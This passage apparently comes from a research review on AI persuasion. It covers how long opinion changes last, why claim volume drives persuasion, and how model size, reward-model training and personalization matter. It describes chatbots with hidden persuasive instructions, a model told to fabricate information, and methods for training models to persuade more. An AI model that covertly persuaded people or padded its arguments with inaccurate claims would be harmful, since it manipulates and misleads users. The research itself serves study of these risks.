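About four and a half months after their conversation, participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. People who had talked with the AI gave 1.4 pence more than people who had talked with a canvasser (−2.2 to 5.0), compared with 14.7 pence more on the day of the conversation. Based on the upper end of the later range, at most about a third of the AI's lead over the canvassers remained.

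Fading matters less when the outcome is a donation, signature or vote than when it is an opinion, because the action still counts after the effect is gone. A campaign needs the effect to last only until the person acts, so a conversation the evening before an election could matter even if the effect is gone a month later.

### Seven surveys about social media

The most detailed record of how the effect fades comes from a side experiment that Velez and colleagues ran in July 2026, before their eight-week trial. They paid participants to discuss social media with the study's chatbot, which had hidden instructions, assigned at random, either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The researchers surveyed participants while the instructions were active and six more times over the next nine weeks or so.

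The table shows, in standard deviations (SD), how much more favorable to social media people were after using the one-sided chatbot. The index combines five statements, two of which appear below it. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.04.

| | During | 3 weeks | 5 weeks | 6 weeks | 7 weeks | 8 weeks | 9 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index of all five statements | 0.173 | 0.101 | 0.062 | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.060 | 0.027 |
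| "Scientists agree that social media is harmful for mental health" | 0.187 | 0.082 | 0.089 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| "Using social media too much harms young people's mental health" | 0.183 | 0.130 | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.094 | 0.070 | 0.032 |

The 0.173 differs from the 0.168 above only because the researchers standardized the answers slightly differently. By the last survey, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero.

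The chatbot's arguments had no detectable effect at any point on agreement that social media helps people stay connected to friends and family, or on support for banning children under 16 from using it. The view that scientists consider social media harmful shifted most and was still about 0.1 SD weaker after eight weeks. The change in this factual belief seems to have lasted longer than the change in the belief about harm to young people, but the standard errors are large enough that the difference could be chance.

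Velez and colleagues did not preregister this experiment, and between a third and a half of the participants missed each survey. Response rates were nearly the same for the two versions of the chatbot, but the people who responded differed somewhat from survey to survey, so the shares of the effect retained are approximate.

The researchers studying universal basic income had planned another survey four weeks after the main trial ended, but they cancelled it because the effect of the hidden persuasion was so small. It is therefore unknown how much of the 0.36 SD effect of the one openly persuasive conversation lasted.

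### Why a constant rate of fading doesn't fit

The one-month and ten-month results on policy are hard to reconcile if the effects fade at a steady rate. Suppose 40% of an effect survives each month, in line with the GPT-4o conversations of 2025. After ten months, 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%, would be left. An effect of 12.9 points would shrink to about a thousandth of a point, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured 1.9 points at ten months, or 14% of the original effect.

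The 14% is uncertain. Dividing the ends of its confidence interval by 12.9 gives a range from about 3% to 26%. But if the effect faded at a steady rate, about 70% of it would have to survive each month for even 3% to be left after ten months, and 82% for 14% to be left. The mixture of delays doesn't explain the gap either, because a steady 40% a month would leave only 1% after five months.

One possibility is that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part stays. If p is the part that lasts and d is the share of the rest that survives each month, the share left after t months is

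R(t) = p + (1 − p) × dᵗ

Setting p to 14% and requiring 40% to be left after one month gives d = 0.30. Another possibility is that nothing is permanent and the fading just gets slower and slower. The curve R(t) = 0.40 × t^(−0.456) also passes through both results. The three accounts give:

| Months after the conversation | Steady 40% a month | Small part lasts | Fading slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
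| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 22% | 29% |
| 5 | 1% | 14% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 14% | 14% |
| 20 | 0% | 14% | 10% |

Existing data are too imprecise to distinguish between the last two columns. At 20 months, the columns differ by four percentage points in the share of the effect retained, or about half a point of opinion, while the ten-month survey had a margin of error of about a point and a half either way. The averages also don't show how the remaining effect is spread across people. An average of 14% could mean that everyone kept about a seventh of the change, or that one person in seven kept all of it and everyone else lost it.

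The one-month and ten-month figures also come from different studies. The ten-month study used newer models, longer conversations and a short list of policies that the debaters had picked. It did not survey participants after one month. If 80% of the effect remained then, a steady rate of decline would fit after all.

The social media experiment did follow the same people over time. Its effect fell from 0.173 to 0.101 in three weeks, which at a steady rate means that about 46% survives each month. That rate predicts every later figure for the index to within one standard error, but nine weeks is too short, and the initial effect too small, to show whether the fading slows down. It is therefore likely, but not certain, that a small part of the effect on policy opinions lasts much longer than the rest.

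### Why corrected conspiracy beliefs might last longer

The effect in the 2024 study did not detectably fade over two months, whereas more than half the effect in the policy experiments was gone after one month. However, in the experiment on antisemitic conspiracy theories, 49% of the effect remained after five weeks, which is not clearly different from the 42% in the policy experiments. The evidence that changes in conspiracy beliefs last longer than changes in policy views therefore depends heavily on the 2024 study.

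Costello and colleagues attribute the persistence to how people were persuaded. Psychologists distinguish a "central route", in which people weigh the arguments, from a "peripheral route", in which they respond to cues such as a speaker's manner or appeals to their emotions. Changes made through the central route tend to last longer. A believer who learns that a key piece of evidence has an ordinary explanation may remember that explanation whenever the theory comes up. *Just the facts* found that the conversations had no effect without counterevidence, which fits this account. The persistence of the belief about what scientists think of social media fits it too.

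But the policy conversations were also full of facts, and their effects still faded. If learning facts makes a change last, it must matter which facts people learn. The debunking model answered evidence that the person already had in mind. In the policy conversations, the AI supplied new facts about an issue that many participants had little reason to think about again. This difference is a plausible explanation, but none of these follow-ups tested whether the people who remembered the facts were the ones who kept their changed views.

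What people hear afterwards could matter as much. People whose opinion on a tax or on immigration has shifted will soon come across the other side's case in the news, but those who have stopped believing that the government hides evidence of aliens will hear little in favor of the theory unless they seek it out. People in the 2024 study also said they were more inclined to unfollow accounts that promoted their conspiracy theory. Opposing arguments can undo a persuasive conversation. In the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, a chatbot led people to believe a conspiracy theory, and a correction minutes later erased that belief.

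If this explanation is right, researchers should find that corrections fade faster for beliefs about fraud in the 2020 election than for beliefs about the Kennedy assassination, because prominent politicians kept repeating the fraud claims. Corrections of antisemitic theories may have faded faster for the same reason, if the people who hold those theories keep hearing them from others, but that experiment differed from the 2024 one in too many other ways to test the explanation.

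Some of those differences could produce the gap even if the effects were equally durable. The conspiracy studies asked American believers about their own version of a theory, while the policy studies asked British people of any opinion about statements the researchers had written. Researchers also calculated persistence in different ways. The 80% and 49% from the antisemitism experiment describe the same people, and a study that reported only whether believers' ratings had risen again would have made the effect look much more durable than it was. The method of calculation can't explain the whole 2024 result, because the difference from the control group in beliefs about other theories also lasted. To find out whether the type of belief matters, researchers would have to randomly assign similar people to conversations about conspiracy theories or policies and re-survey them all on the same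 dates.

### Whether people meant their first answers

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by careless answers or by people saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Someone who moves a slider to please a chatbot or the researchers has little reason to do the same ten months later. People might remember their earlier answers and want to be consistent, but that seems unlikely after so long, especially since most had discussed several policies.

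This argument covers only the part of the effect that lasted, which was 1.9 of the 12.9 points. The other 11 could have been real changes of opinion that faded or polite answers that people never believed, and a follow-up survey can't show which.

Rabb and colleagues offer better evidence on how much of the immediate effect comes from participants trying to please the researchers. They told one group that their belief was a dangerous antisemitic conspiracy theory, but gave no counterarguments. These participants could guess which answer the researchers hoped for about as easily as those who had the debunking conversation. Their belief fell about 4 points more than the control group's, compared with 13 points more after the conversation. If the pressure to please was similar in the two treatment groups, it explains less than a third of the effect.

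The social media experiment gives another reason not to treat fading as a sign of insincerity. Participants knew they might be exposed to persuasion, but nobody told them that the chatbot was instructed to defend social media, and the questions came in a regular weekly survey. They therefore had much less reason to give a polite answer than most participants in these experiments. Their opinions still drifted back about as fast as opinions on policy did in the 2025 experiment.

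## Information as the main driver, and its cost in accuracy

Language models seem to persuade people most effectively with facts, whether the topic is policies, candidates or conspiracy theories. But the settings that produce the most factual claims also tend to produce the most false claims.

### Counting and checking claims

A fact-checkable claim is a statement that evidence could show to be true or false, such as "London began charging drivers in 2003" but not "driving into the city is selfish." *Information density* is the number of such claims a persuader makes in one conversation. Despite its name, it is a total rather than a rate, so a persuader who writes twice as much in the same style scores twice as high.

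For the UK policy experiments of 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to list the claims in 668,823 messages, which produced 466,769 claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100, and the researchers counted anything above 50 as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers did the same for 198 messages. The model's claim counts correlated at 0.87 with the average of the two checkers' counts, and its accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with the average of theirs. The checkers' results correlated less closely with each other, at 0.78 for claim counts and 0.67 for accuracy scores.

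These correlations slightly overstate how well the method works. The researchers picked the 198 messages to cover the whole range from no claims to ten and from entirely false to entirely true, and correlations run higher in a sample that varies so widely. All the messages also came from one model, so the test doesn't show whether the counts are equally good for models that write differently. The researchers also repeated the analysis using participants' agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot" instead of the counts, and got much the same results.

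### Eight ways to persuade

The table compares the eight instructions from the UK experiments with the plainest one, which was to be as persuasive as possible. Effects are in points on the 0–100 scale, and the claim counts come from the last of the three experiments.

| Instruction | Difference from plain instruction, all experiments | Same, third experiment | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
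|---|---|---|---|
| Give new facts and evidence | +2.3 | +2.8 | 21.8 |
| Mix any of the strategies | +1.4 | +1.9 | 12.4 |
| Argue like a professional debater | +1.3 | +1.2 | 12.8 |
| Show that other people agree | 0.0 | −0.9 | 12.0 |
| Tell stories | 0.0 | −0.8 | 6.9 |
| Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.8 | −1.8 | 2.1 |
| Ask and listen first, then argue (deep canvassing) | −1.5 | −3.5 | 2.4 |

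The persuasive effect was 10.6 points when the model was instructed to give facts, compared with 8.3 points under the plain instruction. For the fact-based version, the model was instructed to lead with its strongest evidence, favor facts the person was unlikely to know, cite specific studies and avoid emotional appeals.

Deep canvassing ranked last, although it had worked better than plain argument when people went door to door. Those canvassers wanted to reduce prejudice against a group, whereas the UK participants rated policies, a task where new facts are directly relevant. A language model also has no personal experiences to draw on. For the storytelling version, the researchers told it to attribute its stories to someone it had recently spoken to online. And because the average conversation ended after seven turns, a model that spent the first few asking questions had little time left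 to make a case.

Across the eight instructions, each additional claim went with 0.30 points more opinion change (0.23 to 0.38). Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, this figure doesn't depend on which participants prompted the model to make more claims. But the instructions also change the model's tone, how much it listens and the kind of facts it chooses. In the third experiment, the model made about 12 claims per conversation when it argued that other people agreed and about 13 when it debated, yet debating was two points more persuasive. The content of the claims must therefore matter as well as their number.

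Hackenburg and colleagues also compared persuasive effects across all their combinations of model, training, instruction and personalization. They estimated that the number of claims was associated with 44% of the variation that these settings could explain, and with 75% among models whose developers had already trained them for general use.

In their Canadian election experiment, Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts by telling some of the models, chosen at random, to avoid facts and evidence. After a conversation in favor of the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre, the share of participants who said they would vote for him rose by 7.2 percentage points when the model could use facts and by 2.5 points when it could not. For his opponent Mark Carney, the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on vote choice. They also did not differ significantly in Poland, where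 the researchers split participants among four versions of the chatbot and so had fewer people in each.

These results are uneven, and vote choice is a coarse measure that misses smaller changes in opinion. Still, the results fit the team's analysis of 27 strategies the models used in the conversations. Vargiu and Nai report that supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success, and that emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were less common and less persuasive.

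### Slowing the AI down

The strongest evidence that quantity matters comes from the 2026 contests between AI and expert human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the AI won because it could write so much so fast, and they tested this by slowing it down.

In the first contest, the elite debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. In the next experiment, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to an AI that had to write at roughly the debaters' pace. It waited a random time, averaging 92 seconds, before each reply.

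Message length was harder to control, because the models followed word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore reset each model's limit every day:

new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations completed. If E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 by the halfway point, its target for the second half is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words.

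The slowed AI competed with the debaters after their coaching:

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Turns | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 6.5 | about 37 | |
| AI at human length and pace | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | about 12 | −4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | about 5 | −4.1 |

The debaters' figure of about five claims follows from the researchers' report that coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%.

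When the AI was held to human length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6). The number of turns hardly changed, so extra turns do not explain the unrestricted AI's lead. Participants who talked with the slowed AI rated its arguments about 12 points weaker on a 0–100 scale and felt they had learned about 12 points less. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood were six to seven points lower, but they found the AI 7.5 points more humanlike.

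The researchers interpret this pattern as evidence that the limit mainly removed information. They are probably right, but the limit changed both length and delay, and the waiting could have had its own effects, since six replies at 92 seconds each add up to more than nine minutes.

The claim counts also suggest that something besides the number of claims affected persuasion. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the debaters but only tied with them. If persuasion rose smoothly with the logarithm of the number of claims, from the debaters at five to the unrestricted AI at 37, the slowed AI should have been about two points ahead of the debaters, which is slightly above the measured interval. Perhaps the delay annoyed people, or perhaps the debaters persuaded more per claim. Testing long, slow replies and short, fast ones separately would show how much of the four points came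 from delay.

### Why a close fit is not proof

The first two experiments of 2026 produced 13 group averages, covering the various kinds of human persuader and AI conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues plotted each group's persuasive effect against the logarithm of its average number of claims, and a straight line accounted for 89% of the variation among the averages (R² = 0.89). On this line, each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount of persuasion, so going from five to ten claims helps as much as going from 20 to 40.

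The number of claims also seems to account for the AI's lead over human persuaders. Once the researchers adjusted for it, the difference between the two was no longer distinguishable from zero. When the same analysis included both the number of claims and the number of words, claims predicted persuasion better. The AI's lead did not come from sounding more certain, since it used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for such language did not reduce the lead.

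Still, an R² of 0.89 among group averages is little evidence about individuals. Averaging removes most of the differences in how much people change their minds, so the number of claims could predict group averages almost perfectly but individual changes badly. The R² is also based on only 13 groups, of which only four are groups of human persuaders.

The groups differ in other ways too. Unlike ordinary online workers, elite debaters made their case after hours of research and years of competition. A well-prepared person makes more claims but probably also chooses better ones, answers objections faster and writes more clearly. The researchers randomly assigned participants to persuaders but did not randomly assign the number of claims each persuader made.

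The speed limit and the eight instructions come closer to testing the effect of the number of claims, and they suggest that each extra claim adds less than the one before. In 2025, when conversations typically contained between one and 22 claims, an additional claim was worth 0.30 points. In the speed-limit experiment, the unrestricted AI made 25 more claims than the slowed one and gained 4.2 more points. Even if the delay itself had no effect and the extra claims produced the whole difference, each was worth only 0.17 points. The coaching result also fits these numbers, because at 0.30 points each, the debaters' 1.6 extra claims would have added half a point, far too little for the experiment to detect.

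### More persuasion, more errors

In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate, but accuracy fell where persuasion rose. With the most persuasive combinations of settings, models made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

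The instruction to give facts had the same cost. In the third experiment Hackenburg and colleagues compared four models with and without it:

| Model | Claims when told to give facts | Share accurate | Share accurate with other instructions | Effect when told to give facts, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 10.9 | 84% | 90% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 72% | 82% | 15.5 |
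| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 27.8 | 62% | 78% | 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 35.3 | 45% | 73% | 11.8 |

A plausible reason is that a model soon runs out of well-known facts that support a given policy. If it has to keep producing new facts and specific studies to support them, it will increasingly get them wrong or make them up.

Greater persuasiveness doesn't always come with lower accuracy, though. Training open models on transcripts of successful conversations made their claims 4.9 percentage points more accurate without detectably changing how persuasive they were, whereas selecting the replies most likely to persuade raised persuasion but lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. Grok-3 made the most claims and the most errors, yet it was less persuasive than GPT-4.5. The effect of requiring accuracy also depends on whether the facts support the position being argued. An instruction to be accurate greatly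 weakened GPT-4o's arguments for conspiracy theories but not its arguments against them.

Vargiu and Nai report that in the election experiments, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-leaning ones. This held across countries and language models, even though all the models had instructions to stay factual. Vargiu and Nai attribute the gap to imbalances in what the models "know". The models may be repeating errors that are more common in writing that supports right-leaning candidates, or they may have learned fewer good arguments for that side. Some of the gap could also come from the fact-checking, if the AI that rated the claims had the same political leaning as the AI that made them.

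The extra errors did not obviously make the models more persuasive. In the United States, the pro-Trump model moved opposing voters less than the more accurate pro-Harris model did. The two audiences were different, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of accuracy.

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false claims make a model more persuasive or are only a by-product of making so many claims. They told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Its persuasive effect did not rise, and the estimate was 0.7 points lower than with the ordinary instruction to give facts (−1.7 to 0.3). But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Conversations with the ordinary instruction usually contained around nine claims, so this is about one extra false claim in every four conversations. The test was too weak to show how making false claims freely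 would affect a model's persuasiveness.

In the 2026 contests, inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones were, and just as strongly with participants' sense of having learned a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, so the true error rate accounts for 0.25% of the variation in suspicion. This may be partly because a single survey question measures suspicion poorly and many inaccurate claims look like honest mistakes. Even so, participants evidently could not tell a mostly accurate persuader from a mostly inaccurate one.

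### Learning or volume

Researchers disagree about whether the people being persuaded are learning, much as a reasonable person should, or are impressed by the number of claims, almost regardless of what the claims say.

One reason to think the AI persuaded people by helping them learn is that its lead over human persuaders was larger among participants who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4). People who hear relevant evidence they didn't know ought to change their minds somewhat, and the less they knew, the more they should change. The diminishing value of each extra claim also fits this explanation, because later arguments overlap with earlier ones. Across the eight instructions in 2025, persuasion correlated at least as closely with participants' sense of having learned a lot (0.90) as with the number of claims (0.77). The number of claims also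 doesn't seem to be all that mattered, because telling people that others agree worked less well than debating, even though the models made nearly as many claims.

The persuasiveness of false claims is weaker evidence against this reading than it seems. Someone who can't check a claim during a conversation has to judge it by how plausible it sounds and how reliable the source usually is. If about eight in ten of a model's claims are true, a person can reasonably give each one some weight, even though this means giving the false claims as much weight as the true ones.

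Some evidence also suggests that false claims persuade less than accurate ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues analyzed the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones together in their third experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with only 0.01 points more (0.31 − 0.30). Inaccurate claims were also associated with significantly less persuasion than accurate ones in one of their other three datasets, but not in the other two. These are again comparisons of group averages, and a model that gets many facts wrong may also argue badly in other ways.

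The sheer number of claims an AI makes may help persuade people. In a typical 14-minute conversation, an unrestricted AI makes 37 claims, or one every 23 seconds, while the person is also reading, thinking and typing replies. Hardly anyone can evaluate evidence at that rate. But people can notice that the AI seems to have an answer to everything, and they may conclude that its case must be strong. Psychologists call this kind of shortcut a heuristic, and the idea that people use the number of arguments in this way goes back to work by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo in the 1980s.

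This would explain why people could not tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones and were persuaded by both. It would also explain why the total number of claims predicted the 13 group averages better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). If so, people who feel they have learned a lot may not have, since a large amount of confident detail could produce that feeling by itself.

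Hackenburg and colleagues offer another possible explanation. A persuader who makes 37 claims has more chances than one who makes five to make the argument that matters to a particular person. The other 36 claims might have no effect, and the person would still have changed their mind for a reason. The researchers say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Much of the evidence fits both main readings, because both predict that convincing falsehoods will persuade people who can't check them. Debating and citing other people's agreement differ in how much they persuade, which counts against an account based on numbers alone, though numbers may still explain part of the effect.

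An experiment could separate the two by varying the number of claims and their relevance independently. All participants would get messages of the same length at the same pace, so that neither length nor delay could explain a difference between groups. One group would read 12 relevant claims padded with ordinary prose. A second would read the same 12 claims plus 25 accurate facts that sound related to the policy but give no reason to support it, such as the dates of earlier laws and the names of the committees that discussed them. A third would read 37 relevant claims.

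If people are learning from what the claims say, the 25 empty facts should move the second group no further than the first. If they are responding to the number of claims, the second group should move about as far as the third. If the gap between 12 and 37 claims is again about four points, and ratings vary as much as in the earlier worked example, around 220 people per group would give a good chance of detecting it. A few weeks later, researchers could ask participants which claims they remember and then tell them which of those were false. People who changed their minds because of a false claim should then move back.

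## Model size, training and personalization

Some language models persuade much better than others, and the reason affects who will control the most persuasive ones. If size is the main reason, they will belong to the few companies that can afford to train the largest models. If extra training can make a small model just as persuasive, many more people could build one. If persuasion depends mostly on knowing a lot about each person, whoever holds that data will have the advantage.

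### Larger models and single messages

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the values set during training. For *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models of very different sizes write 720 messages on ten American policy issues. They gave all the open models the same brief training in following instructions, so that these models differed mainly in size. In a survey of 25,982 Americans, some people then read one message of 150 to 250 words, while a control group read nothing.

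A message from a model of average size, about 38 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.8 points. Each doubling in size added about 0.9 points. The researchers call these sharply diminishing returns, because each doubling takes twice as many additional parameters as the last for the same gain. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the most advanced models at the time, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. But Qwen1.5-7B was unusually persuasive for its size. If the two large models had 300 billion parameters, as the researchers assumed, the overall trend would put them almost five points ahead of a typical 7-billion-parameter model.

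A constant gain per doubling does not imply a ceiling, but the researchers predicted one from a separate analysis. They scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once they adjusted for this score, model size no longer predicted persuasion. The most advanced models already had perfect scores, so they had no room to improve on it. Larger models therefore seemed to persuade better only because they met these basic requirements more reliably. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a related result in which, when instructed to, a model with 7 billion parameters adjusted its persuasive language less than larger models did.

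The adjustment was not part of the original plan, and it applies to the short messages studied in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. In a conversation, a model also has to answer objections, which a score for grammar and topic doesn't measure.

### Larger models in conversation

In the UK policy experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured model size by the number of arithmetic operations in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For open models, this number is six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of words and word fragments in the training text. A model trained on more text therefore counts as larger, even if it has no more parameters.

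Each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.6 points to the persuasive effect (1.1 to 2.1). For a k-fold increase, the gain is

gain = 1.6 × log₁₀(k)

Doubling the computing power therefore adds about half a point. To gain five points from size alone, developers would need roughly 1,300 times the computing power (10^(5/1.6)). This figure is very rough because the slope is uncertain, and the ends of its interval give about 220 and 47,000 times.

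The researchers gave ten open models identical training for conversation. Six of them show the pattern:

| Model | Parameters, in billions | Computing power (smallest model = 1) | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7 | 23 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 100 | 5.2 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 72 | 180 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 875 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 5,063 | 8.7 |

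The gains may shrink toward the top of this range. A curve predicted the ten models' results slightly better than a straight line did, but not by enough for Hackenburg and colleagues to prefer it.

### Why models of similar size differ

After pre-training, developers train a model further to make it useful in conversation, which is called post-training. Among models post-trained by their own developers, size had no reliable effect. The estimate was 0.3 points per tenfold increase in computing power, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9.

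Qwen1.5-72B moved opinion by 6.3 points with the researchers' basic conversational training, while the developer's own chat version of the same model moved it by 8.7 points. By the formula above, gaining those extra 2.4 points by increasing the model's size would take about 30 times the computing power.

The difference was even larger between two versions of GPT-4o. The one OpenAI released in March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, although the researchers assumed that both had used the same computing power in pre-training. The March version was also 2.7 points more persuasive than Grok-3, even though Grok-3 had used about 12 times as much computing power. These comparisons rely on outside estimates of computing power, mostly from the research organization Epoch AI, because the companies don't publish the figures.

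Post-training can affect how much a model writes, how readily it offers evidence and how firmly it keeps to its assigned side. The newer GPT-4o made far more factual claims than the older version, which probably explains part of its persuasive advantage. But OpenAI has not disclosed everything it changed, so outsiders can't tell which part of the training made the model more persuasive.

### Training a model to persuade

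Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two methods of making the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter Llama models more persuasive.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to imitate good examples:

1. The researchers took the conversations from their first experiment and discarded those held by the least persuasive models.
2. They predicted each person's final rating from the first rating, the issue, and facts such as age and party. They then kept the quarter of conversations in which the final rating most exceeded the prediction.
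3. They trained the Llama models on about 9,300 of these conversations, so that the models would write similar replies.

*Reward modeling* trains a second model to judge the persuader's replies:

1. The researchers cut 56,283 earlier conversations into partial ones that ended after the first turn, the second turn, and so on.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from each partial conversation, how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be.
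3. In new conversations, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

The persuasive effects, in points, were:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic conversational training only | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Reward model | 9.0 | 9.8 |
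| Both | 9.1 | 9.9 |

On average, the reward model added 2.3 points. Supervised fine-tuning added 0.3, which could be due to chance. One likely reason for the small gain is that one person's change of opinion is a weak measure of how persuasive the conversation was. Suppose final ratings differ from their predicted values with a standard deviation (SD) of 15 points, while the persuasiveness of conversations has an SD of only 3. The top quarter of a normal distribution averages 1.27 SD above the mean, so the selected conversations would be only 1.27 × 3² / 15, or about 0.8 points, more persuasive than average. A model that imitated them perfectly would therefore gain less than a point.

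A reward model's benefit depends on having different replies to choose from. If the quality of the candidate replies is normally distributed, the expected gain from each choice is roughly

gain = r × s × m

Here s is the standard deviation of quality among the candidates, r is the correlation between the reward model's scores and true quality, and m depends on the number of candidates. It is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20, so writing eight more replies adds only about 15% to the gain. If the replies are similar, s is small and choosing among them achieves little. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this is why the reward model added only 0.6 points (0.2 to 1.1) to commercial models, whose replies tend to be more consistent.

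The paper's summary reports gains of up to 51% from post-training and up to 27% from prompting, meaning the choice of instructions. The 51% is the improvement in the small Llama model, from 5.9 to 9.0 points. The same method improved the large Llama by 28% and commercial models by about 6%. The 27% is the average gain, across models, from the instruction to give facts. A paragraph of instructions therefore achieved more with commercial models than the researchers' reward model did. The evidence that post-training matters more for the most advanced models comes mainly from the two versions of GPT-4o.

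With the reward model, the small Llama moved opinion by 9.0 points, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which moved opinion by about 8.6. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones. That seems plausible, but the reward model that chose every reply was a version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained and controls. Anyone copying the method would need an open model to choose the replies, as well as thousands of conversations with opinions measured before and after.

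The method could also become more powerful, because in these experiments the reward model chose only among replies that followed the same instruction and could not switch from facts to a story when a story would work better. Its effect did not come mainly from adding facts. It raised the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation, which at 0.30 points per claim would account for only about a third of a point.

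### Facts about the person

Personalization means giving a model facts about a person so it can tailor its arguments to them. When campaigns do this for individuals or small groups, it is often called microtargeting. The best-known evidence that personalization makes AI more persuasive comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assigned 900 people to ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each participant argued for an assigned side against GPT-4 or another person. Half the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

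The researchers measured how far participants moved toward their opponent's side, using odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. They compared each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data:

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% | −16% to +77% |
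| Human with personal data | −16% | −42% to +23% |

People who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data had 81% higher odds of ending with more agreement than people who debated a human without such data. If someone debating a human has a 50% chance of ending above a certain level of agreement, this increase raises the chance to 64%. The 81% figure combines the effect of the data with the effect of the AI, but *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as the gain from personalization alone.

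Giving GPT-4 personal data raised the odds by 49% compared with GPT-4 without the data, with an interval from −3% to +128%. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues changed the figure to p = 0.07 in *Author Correction* and wrote that the comparison can't establish an advantage from personalization.

The UK experiments measured the gain from personalization much more precisely. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's first rating and written reasons for it. In the later experiments, they also used facts such as age, education and party when training models and choosing replies. Personalization added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points. The separate estimates for different models and methods were all below one point.

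The two results are compatible, since a true gain from personal data of half a point on a 100-point scale would fit both. In the debate study, the 81% increase in odds corresponded to 0.36 steps on a five-point scale, or 9 points out of 100. By the same rough conversion, the gain from personal data was about 6 points, with an interval from just below zero to about 12.

The format may also have made personal data more useful in the debates. GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose a few arguments well. A model that writes 300 words at a time is more likely to include a suitable argument even without personal data. No experiment has yet tested this explanation by varying message length and personalization separately.

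*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that GPT-4's tailored written political messages were no more persuasive than its generic ones, however many personal attributes the model received. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the same arguments may work best on most people, or that GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with their critics that the result was not conclusive and that better models might make better use of the personal data. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for customized messages.

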